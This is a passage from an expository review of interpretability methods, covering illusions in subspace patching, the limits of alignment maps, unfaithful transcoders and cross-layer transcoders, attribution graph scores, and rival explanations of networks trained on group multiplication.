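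Makelov and colleagues call a direction *disconnected* if no change along it can affect the output, like h₁. A direction is *dormant* if swapping in values from real inputs makes almost no difference to the output, but some other value would change it, like h₂. Patching either unit alone does nothing. Patching along v changes the output because the inputs differ in h₁ and the output depends on h₂. The effect is strongest when v combines the two equally.

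### The name task and factual recall

Transformer MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and then combines them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space therefore can't affect anything later.

The layer 8 MLP lies between the name circuit's S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, which should make GPT-2 choose the wrong name. Their main score is

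1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (original logit difference)

At 0 percent the patch has no effect, and at 100 percent the model no longer prefers either name. The table also shows how often the model's top answer became the wrong name.

| Part replaced | Preference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
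| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction has no effect by itself, but removing it eliminates most of the direction's effect. The disconnected part and the rest of the direction are about equally long, as expected from the three-unit example.

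The direction learned in the residual stream hardly depends on its disconnected part. Later components can read every direction in the residual stream, which makes that part harder to define, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the three name movers can't read it. They also calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that the learned direction carries information the name movers use.

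The MLP result was measured on test sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain it. The effect doesn't depend on what the MLP learned either. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This removed more of the model's preference than the original patch did. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP is involved in the task.

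The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, and replacing the whole MLP activation had little effect.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the output weights of one MLP, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Dormant pathways may explain why. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. They measured how much of the gap between the new answer's original probability and 100 percent each change closed. With the disconnected part of the direction removed, this fraction was always below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a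 dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of a direction and patching again. If the effect survives, that is evidence against an illusion. Researchers can also check whether real inputs differ along the part that remains. Makelov and colleagues also advise searching for directions in the residual stream, since everything earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it, and identifying which components write to the direction and read from it.

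### Are these directions illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that the test also fails directions that everyone considers sound. One example is h₃, or (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct direction in the three-unit network. It is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which lies along the output weights, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which is disconnected. When Wu and colleagues patched from 5 into 1 using only the first part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 percent of the effect remained, so h₃ would count as an illusion too.

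They argue that this is normal. A change in the input alters an activation in many directions, including some that later layers do not use. Training does not force a network to represent a variable only in the directions that later layers use. A sound representation spread over many units will therefore usually have a disconnected part, which a method such as DAS should be able to find. On this view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about the geometry of the network.

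The figure of 20 percent arises because Wu and colleagues used (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it, whereas subspace patching uses directions of length 1. They expected rescaling to make h₃ look even worse, but the rescaled patch changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line. Without rescaling, it keeps 40 percent, twice as much as h₃. Neither version of the test shows h₃ to be the better direction, so Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds.

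Removing only h₁ would make the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 fail and leave the patch along h₃ working, which is the result Makelov and colleagues want. But this test treats the three units as the natural parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing the same hidden activation with rotated axes gives (1, 1, 0)/√2 the role of h₃.

The example can't settle the matter because both patches produce the same output. Patching h₃ gives the activation (1, 0, 5), and patching the other direction gives (3, 2, 1). The difference, (2, 2, −4), adds 2 × 2 − 4 = 0 to the output. In Grant and colleagues' sense, this difference is harmless to a claim about the whole layer, but not necessarily to a claim about single units.

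For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues give a different reason for treating the network's natural parts as the units of analysis. They argue that attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, and that the direction in the MLP would look sound only if researchers mixed the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The patch in the MLP produced the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. They object that the main score can be large when nothing important has changed. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, it removes half of the model's preference but doesn't change its answer.

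That objection is weaker for typical sentences in the name task. Removing 46.7 percent of the usual logit difference leaves the correct name about 6 times as probable as the wrong one, instead of more than 30 times. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one direction in one component, since several heads normally share the job. Three components with the same effect could together reverse the answer.

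The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups largely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching produced the predicted name about 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. The groups disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP would mean. The MLP might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, and patching one direction might separate them, which would also explain why replacing the whole activation does so little. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that signals cancel this neatly in so many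 MLPs. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example of such cancellation as evidence of hidden causal structure. However an illusion is defined, the experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on the practical question, because it shows that a patch can succeed without revealing anything the MLP learned.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Wu and colleagues prefer a score called interchange intervention accuracy, which tests a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network works out whether the repeated name came first or second, stores the result, and uses it to choose a name. Researchers take two sentences and calculate what the algorithm would answer for the first if its stored result came from the second. They then run the network on the first sentence, replacing the matching part of its activation with the value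 from the second. The score is the share of sentence pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

A high score shows that researchers can control the network as if it were running the algorithm, but it doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about exact agreement of this kind.

The score also depends on how researchers choose the part to swap. They convert the activation into a new list of numbers using a reversible function called an alignment map, swap some of these numbers, and convert the list back. In ordinary DAS, the map only rotates the activation, so each new number is the activation's position along one direction. But causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible map.

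Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
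- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

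Roughly, the proof works because each activation uniquely identifies its input. Swapping numbers between two inputs usually creates a list that no real input produces. An unrestricted map can convert that list into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network gets its answers.

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily a computer can learn such maps. In their first task, the input is four vectors, and the goal is to decide whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". They trained a small three-layer network to do this almost perfectly, then measured interchange accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately. With rotations as the maps, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a reversible neural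 network as the map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The lower accuracy might suggest that the network had already combined the two results by the third layer, but that evidence depends on using rotations.

The most complex maps also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 percent, so the maps recovered at least 60 percent of the accuracy available above chance.

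The results on the name task were more extreme. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm that stores which of two orders the names follow. The maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on models with random weights, at every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task even when fully trained, but the researchers could still match the algorithm to them, though less accurately. With a random network's score as the baseline, performance recovered for a perfect match to a trained model would be 0/0, because the match and the baseline would both score 100 percent.

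The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these random models. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. One hypothesis for the equality task was that the network stores a copy of the first vector. For this hypothesis, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, apparently because even the most complex one was too small.

### Restricting the map and testing it elsewhere

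One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map scored nearly 100 percent throughout training. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Using a linear map also assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions, and whether it does is one of the things researchers want to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception in a pretrained large language model, but it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way.

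Another remedy is to test the map on different data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the complex maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the maps scored poorly, as one would expect if they had memorised how to handle particular names.

Testing on different data can also reveal differences between linear maps. In the small classifiers that Grant and colleagues studied, the distance between altered and natural activations explained 73 percent of the variation in how well the maps worked on classes left out of training.

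Requiring a direction to be linear and testing it on new sentences does not rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues found, since their MLP direction met both conditions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this illusion is a special case of a broader problem, which does not require a disconnected direction. Suppose a model normally uses one direction to distinguish male from female subjects and another to choose between singular and plural verbs. A linear map can link the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb from "is" to "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a reversible linear map that makes such a link always exists if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and each is compact enough.

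One test of this used Pythia-1B and the sentences "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". English verbs don't agree with gender, so the model had no reason to learn this rule. Rotations had only a modest effect on the verb. A slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch or skew two of the rotated numbers, controlled the verb strongly on new sentences.

The same kind of map found a more believable variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which can add two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one into the tens column, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If the model stores the carry as a variable, patching it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The map, which is more flexible than a rotation, found such a variable when rotations had not.

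To check whether Llama uses this variable, the researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional plane they had found with the map. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. Both kinds of sum lay in a region where the patch had no effect. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

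They then removed the plane from the activation, and Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random planes left it at 99.1 percent on average. The small drop suggests that Llama can add without this plane, but they acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the loss. Llama could also store the carry somewhere else.

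## Transcoders that match outputs by a different computation

A flexible enough alignment map can implement an algorithm that the network never uses. Transcoders pose a similar risk because they are trained only to reproduce a layer's output with few active features. In one experiment, a transcoder reproduced every output of a small two-step network but calculated the final answer without using the first step's results.

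Imitating a layer is still a stronger test than reconstructing its output, because a transcoder has to compute that output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE could get a perfect score by copying the activation it receives. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

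In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) argues that transcoders can also mislead in a way that SAEs can't. An SAE describes only what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder describes how a layer computes its outputs. A transcoder can match the layer's outputs on its training data while computing them differently, so it may give different outputs on unusual inputs. The difference is limited because each transcoder replaces only one step and has to match the real activations after it. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would almost have to be the same program.

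### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah's example is a layer that takes in a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It uses two units for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. The training data consisted of lists of numbers, each either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learned units almost identical to the layer's own.

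Olah then replaced about 5 percent of the training data with copies of a single list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The layer treats p like any other list, but the transcoder learned a feature that recognises p and outputs all of it at once:

contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the list, and λ and b are learned constants. If λ is 1 and b is 2, the feature's strength on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs exactly p. The feature's strength is zero on any list whose first three numbers add up to 2 or less.

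Memorising p can't make the output more accurate, because the layer's own method has no error. But memorising needs only one active feature on p, while the layer's method needs three, and training penalises active features, so memorising lowers the total training loss. Olah found that memorisation depended on p's frequency multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The ordinary features also have to change, or the transcoder would output each 1 in p twice. In Olah's experiment, the features for the first three numbers shifted and stopped being active on p. The feature for the first number might compute ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), which is 0 on p and still correct when x₂ and x₃ are zero. If all three features changed like this, the transcoder would turn (1, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the real layer would leave it unchanged. If such lists were rare, this error would barely affect an average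 over the training data.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian lists how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If the first number in p rises, only the first output of the real layer rises, whereas the memorising feature raises the first three outputs together. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed this feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

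A transcoder can partly evade the Jacobian-matching penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active, because these change the Jacobian a lot and add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah also doesn't think a good transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly. Real networks probably spread each feature over neurons it shares with other features, which adds many small effects that an explanation can leave out. Olah calls all of these results very preliminary.

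### Comparing transcoders with real layers

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared a transcoder's Jacobian with the real MLP's in Google's Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from what they call neuron features, which closely match a single neuron in both what they respond to and what they output. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

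Even a good transcoder might not match the Jacobian closely, so a similarity of 0.3 doesn't mean that the transcoder captures 30 percent of the mechanism. But in the late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, matched the Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders whose features initially pointed in the directions of neurons instead of random directions. Training reached the same loss faster, and the share of features that resembled a neuron on the input side rose from 11 to 92 percent. Two transcoders for the same layer can therefore have the same loss but very different features.

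Two ways of scoring outputs can rank the same methods differently. Keeping only the most active neurons and correcting their combined output with one trained linear map changed Gemma's predictions less than using transcoders did. But the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output much more accurately, so part of what they reconstruct seems to have little effect on the predictions.

The other features may still be useful. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features. Their Jacobian comparison covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't show how the transcoder and the MLP would respond to large ones.

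### Skipping the intermediate step

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses this design because language models often strengthen the same feature across successive layers. One cross-layer feature can replace all of these repeated features, which makes the explanation much shorter.

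It can also remove steps that matter. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a hand-built network that takes in four values, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The network checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

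If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

so i is 1 only if both pairs differ. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the first layer sets e and g to 1, and the second layer uses them to set i to 1.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with about two active features per input, all in the first layer. One feature detects the whole input (1, −1, 1, −1) and directly sets e, g and i. Three others do the same for the other inputs where both pairs differ, and four more cover the remaining inputs. The transcoder still outputs the intermediate results, but it doesn't use them to calculate i, which depends entirely on them in the real network.

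Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network got the second step right. The second-layer transcoder could set i only from that layer's input, and it learned to read e, f, g and h.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Some cross-layer transcoders limit only the number of active features, so an active feature can contribute to more layers without counting more towards the limit. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that contributes with strength 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The penalty isn't exactly proportional to length, but it still encourages computing a result early and sending it to many layers.

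### Do real cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

The same researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the contribution of the ordinary transcoders' features was spread fairly evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

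They also looked at how Gemma continues a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The ordinary transcoders suggested that general features for lists of present-tense verbs work together with features for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder suggested that Gemma had memorised the passage. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, Gemma predicted "selling" instead, and a similar change occurred in a licence they made up. This supports the general-feature account, but they acknowledge that nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, and the cross-layer account could be right here.

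One reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the small network on values other than 1 and −1. A member of the team replied that two different methods can agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Another reader had tried one of the team's proposed remedies, penalising a feature's output to each layer separately, in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3. It made little difference to how active features were distributed across the layers.

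Ameisen and colleagues had themselves noticed a possible case of skipping. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their model answers "Denmark". With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder showed no such interaction. They write that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model if the model really works this way.

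### Replacing every layer at once

Ameisen and colleagues tested their transcoders by replacing every MLP in an 18-layer language model and checking whether its most likely next token stayed the same. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million features, the token stayed the same 50 percent of the time. They tested only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

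Errors accumulate in this test because each layer receives input distorted by earlier replacements. If replacing each of the model's 17 MLPs independently had a 4 percent chance of spoiling the answer, replacing them all would leave the answer intact about 50 percent of the time (0.96¹⁷). Scores for single layers can therefore be excellent even if replacing all the MLPs together often spoils the answer.

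*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes the same problem in a network that classifies images. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders scored about the same, so the scores do little to show which kind better describes the network's steps. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the test to image generators, which run the same network repeatedly, and replaces all 32 MLPs on every run.

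Some replacements do much better. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7 percent of the time on the study's own prompts. The paper concludes that its failure to find a certain type of circuit in that model wasn't due to poor transcoders. But the cross-layer transcoder for the Boolean network matched every output even though it had no active features in the second layer.

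### Error terms and graph scores

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement by adding an error term at each layer, equal to the real MLP's output minus the transcoder's. They also keep the attention patterns and the activation rescaling factors from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It would do so even if the transcoders always output zeros, because the error terms would then equal the MLPs' full outputs. Performance recovered is therefore 100 percent by construction and doesn't measure how complete the explanation is.

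The corrected replacement lets researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no explanation of their own. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on them:

- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or the prompt's tokens, with more weight for nodes that affect the answer more.
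- The replacement score is the share of influence that travels all the way from the prompt to the answer without starting at an error node.

These scores measure how much of a perfect match comes from unexplained corrections. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

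The large gap in the replacement score may come mostly from shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If 80 percent of the input is explained at each step, then about 60 percent (0.8^2.3) is explained over a path of 2.3 steps. With 78 percent at each step and 3.7 steps, about 40 percent is explained. These rough estimates are close to the real scores. A transcoder that skips steps would also have shorter paths, so an unfaithful transcoder can get a higher replacement score. In the Boolean network, the cross-layer transcoder makes no errors, so both of its scores would be perfect.

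The graph scores also don't always rise as reconstruction improves. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the SAE with the highest completeness and replacement scores had slightly worse reconstruction error than one of the alternatives.

Keeping the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap that neither score measures. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question, but it couldn't explain how the model determined that B was correct, because that step depended on the attention patterns. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Hanna, Piotrowski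 and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software for making such graphs, and warned of the same problems with attention and large error terms.

### Predicting the effects of a change

A perturbation test changes a feature and checks whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. This can reveal a step that the replacement skips. In the Boolean network, setting e, f, g and h to zero after the first layer changes i from 1 to 0. In the cross-layer replacement, i stays at 1 because the features in the first layer have already set it.

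Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the actual effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical ordering. The graphs therefore contain information about the model, but part of the agreement is guaranteed by the test's design, because with attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another follows from simple arithmetic. The experiments mainly test the indirect effects that come after it.

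A feature can also seem irrelevant because other features make up for its removal. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most cross-layer features had no effect when removed one at a time. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the original model with the corrected replacement, which initially agreed with it exactly at every layer. They made the same change in both models and measured how the activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40 percent of the response's squared size. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the response.

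Larger cross-layer transcoders matched the original model's top prediction more often, but the largest ones were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the model's response to a change, and worse at predicting the size of that response after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors are partly due to the replacement keeping the model's rescaling fixed. Ordinary transcoders predicted the direction about as well as cross-layer ones, even though their replacement score on the "telephone" prompt was much lower.

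## Three explanations of networks that learned group multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that small networks trained to combine permutations do so by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained very similar networks and concluded that they sort permutations into blocks. Both papers reported ablations in which the networks kept nearly all their performance without the parts each paper considered irrelevant. A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn explanations of such networks into proofs of their accuracy. The networks are almost always right, but the proofs based on blocks guaranteed a minimum accuracy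 of only 0 percent. Proofs based on the 2024 paper's own explanation guaranteed a minimum of 50 percent on average.

### The task

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects. Swapping the first and third of four objects turns 1234 into 3214, and then reversing the order gives 4123. The two steps together are also a permutation, called their product. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2341 instead, so the order of the steps matters. Roughly, a group is a set of elements with a product like this one. The product of any two elements is also in the set, one element changes nothing, and every element can be undone by an element of the set.

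Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group S5. The network receives two of them, x and y, and has to name their product. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and all three groups of researchers trained their S5 networks on 40 percent of them. The networks have one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons. Each neuron has a list of numbers for the first input, another for the second and a third for the possible answers. Apart from a constant that Wu and colleagues added for each answer, the score of a candidate answer z is the sum over all neurons of

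u(z) × ReLU(l(x) + r(y))

where l, r and u are the neuron's three lists.

The papers describe the same set-up, but each team trained its own networks. Chughtai and colleagues studied one S5 network in detail and then checked others. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks. Wu and colleagues trained 100, using different training settings and a tenth as many passes through the data, and noticed no important difference in the result.

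### Multiplying matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for their product. The simplest useful one is the *sign* representation, which assigns a single number, 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. It can only narrow the answer to 60 candidates. The *standard* representation gives every permutation in S5 a different four-by-four matrix.

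Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate z by

trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x, z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If z is the right answer, z⁻¹ undoes the product and the result is the identity matrix. Its trace is 4 in the standard representation, while any wrong answer gives a trace of at most 2.

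In the network the researchers studied most closely, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only this part of the scores lowered the loss by 70 percent, and removing the rest made no difference. Performance recovered was therefore slightly above 100 percent. When they removed the standard matrix of the product from the hidden layer, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from giving all 120 answers the same probability.

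Other results were less tidy. In four S5 networks with different random starts, the traces explained 85, 60, 59 and 39 percent of the variance in the scores. Chughtai and colleagues think this is because ReLU units can only approximate multiplication and leave by-products in the scores. They could show exactly how the neurons multiply two signs, s and t:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

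They expected the network to multiply larger matrices in a similar way, but didn't work out how.

### Sorting permutations into blocks

Of the 120 permutations, 24 leave the object in place 1 where it is. Combining any two of these gives one of the 24, so they form a smaller group inside S5, called a subgroup. The other 96 permutations form four more blocks of 24, one for each place they move that object to. All five blocks are called cosets, and other subgroups divide S5 into different cosets.

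Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron tests whether the product lies in a particular coset, such as the set of permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5. The permutation that acts first moves this object to some place, and the second must move it from there to place 5. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first permutation contributes the value of the place where it puts the object, and the second contributes minus the value of the place from which it moves an object to place 5. The total is zero exactly when these are the same place, which is when the product lies in the coset.

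ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed. An active neuron means the product has failed the test, and the network gives higher scores to candidates that also fail it. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any permutation.

Stander and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of neurons in their S5 networks, and in another 100 networks trained on permutations of six objects, varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. For most of these neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. In the other two, accuracy was then 98 and 99 percent.

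They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation. The matrix explanation also gave no reason for neurons to be constant on cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had plotted one network's inputs and seen clusters that matched cosets, but could not tell whether the clusters meant anything.

The match between traces and output scores fits both explanations equally well. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of objects its permutation leaves in place, minus one, so the trace for a candidate z is the number of objects that z and the correct product move to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets would therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices.

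### What both explanations left out

In all 100 of Wu and colleagues' S5 networks, the neurons used the numbers in one representation's matrices and were also nearly constant on cosets. Both earlier teams had described real properties of the neurons, so differences between their networks probably don't account for the dispute. Wu and colleagues argue that neither team had explained how the neurons work together. The matrix explanation leaves out how the ReLU units do the multiplication. In the coset explanation, many different sets of values would cancel where they should, but some of them would also nearly cancel where they shouldn't.

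Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by changing the networks in ways that should either break the cancellation or leave it intact. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group these networks learned has no subgroups with useful cosets, so they can't be using the coset method. The table shows the average accuracy after each change.

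| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the lists for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's list | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Each change had the same kind of effect on both sets of networks. Stander and colleagues had put particular weight on the finding that using absolute values lowered the loss, which the matrix explanation didn't predict. But the loss also fell in the networks that add modulo 53. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and Wu and colleagues show that in their own account of S5 the t/2 terms cancel when summed over the neurons. Using the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the activations, so a network that is already right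 assigns the right answer a higher probability. These experiments could have exposed a wrong explanation, but passing them is weak evidence for the coset explanation in particular.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation combines the two patterns. The standard matrices move five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, just as the permutations move five objects. (For four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) The network uses one direction, and each place's value in the earlier example is how far its point extends in that direction. All the neurons that use the same set of points share these values, and all 25 tests have the same total weight.

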